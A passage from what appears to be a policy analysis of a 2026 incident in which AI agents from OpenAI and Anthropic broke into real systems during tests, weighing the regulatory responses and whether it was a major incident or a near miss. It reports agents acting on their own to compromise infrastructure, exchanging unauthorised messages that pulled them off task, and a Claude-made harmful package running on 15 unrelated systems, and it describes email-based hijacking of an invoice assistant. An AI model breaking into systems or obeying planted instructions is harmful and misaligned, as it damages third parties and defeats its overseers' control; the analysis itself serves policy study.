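| OpenAI stops tests and models | One day before to four days after | No, but some of its longer-term measures were | No, the company chose to |
| Anthropic stops tests and reviews records | 2 days | No sign of it | No, the company chose to |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 2 days | Yes, the draft dates from 13 July | Only if Congress passes it |
| EU requests for information | About 12 weeks | The law and powers were, but not the inquiry | The Act does, but its reach is disputed |
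| Ten practices | 87 days | In part | No |
| Three bills of December | More than four months | In part | Only if Congress passes them |

The incident clearly caused the companies' pauses and Anthropic's review, which Anthropic says it began because of OpenAI's disclosure. In the EU inquiry, the incident determined where the AI Office first used its powers, but those powers were due to start on 2 August regardless of what happened in July.

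The break-in probably led the agencies to publish the ten practices sooner and supplied much of the document's detail. The agencies write that "these incidents" raise new considerations, and they probably would not have stressed unauthorised messages between agents if OpenAI's agents had not just exchanged them. But NIST might well have published something on the subject eventually. It had asked about incident response in January and discussed agents' malfunctions at its workshop in May, and the document's stages come largely from its existing cybersecurity guidance.

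Other work did not speed up. NIST still had no draft overlay for agents in December, and there is no agreed pass mark for agents' resistance to attack. In Europe, the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements took effect on 27 July, between OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's. Politicians had agreed to the delay before either disclosure.

Much as in the historical cases, the speed of the response depended on how many people had to consent. A company can stop its own tests in a day. Three agencies needed less than three months to publish voluntary advice. Congress needs majorities in both chambers, and it had passed none of the bills. Most of the burden so far has fallen on the developers, through slower research and tighter security. It is hard to tell whether safety has improved, because the main evidence comes from the developers.

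### A major incident or a near miss

Some people will see the Hugging Face break-in as the predicted major incident. It fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden, it revealed the possibility of much greater harm, and the public and officials learned of it at the same time. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common. On this reading, norms are now forming in the usual order, with voluntary practices first, then investigations, and then perhaps a law.

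Others will point to how little harm the agents did. They took some internal data and code from Hugging Face, and Anthropic's most serious case exposed a few hundred rows of data. There were no reported deaths or injuries. Strictly speaking, these were control incidents, because agents broke into real systems. But compared with the Equifax breach, they were a near miss for a much worse event. On this reading, the modest official response is about what one would expect, and the argument has not yet been properly tested.

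The second reading is better if harm, and not the political response, is the measure of seriousness.

Whether the break-in was a serious incident or a near miss, it does not confirm that firm norms come only after a serious incident. If it was serious, it had led to no new requirement with a penalty in the first four and a half months, although the three-year limit used for the historical cases runs until July 2029. If it was a near miss, it was still enough to get major developers to search their records and three agencies to agree on ten practices. The AI Act's duties for model developers, the only binding rules that regulators are now trying to apply across the EU, predate the break-in. The events of 2026 support the weaker claim that incidents speed things up, mainly for steps that one company or agency can take alone.

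### What this does for hijacked agents

The agents in the summer incidents acted on their own, during tests with safeguards off. The small company's invoice assistant faces a different danger, which is that a stranger's email could trick it into redirecting a payment. Under the October practices, a hijacking counts as an instructed action, so it falls outside their main subject. Stricter isolation for OpenAI's research machines will not help the assistant either, because it has to be connected to the outside world to pay suppliers.

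Ordinary products may also be much less prone to this kind of escape. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a failure it had just studied. If the result is roughly right, the break-ins are better evidence of what the models can do than of what customers' agents are likely to do.

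These incidents overlap somewhat with attacks that use planted instructions. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had helped pull models away from their assigned tasks, much as a planted instruction does, and it plans to train models to resist messages from unverified sources. Limiting an agent's access and network connections would also help in both situations.

The small company is more directly exposed as a possible victim. Claude's harmful package ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with Anthropic's test, and any business that installs public software could have been among them. Better containment by AI developers would reduce that risk, but it would not protect the company from emails that ask the assistant to pay a different account.
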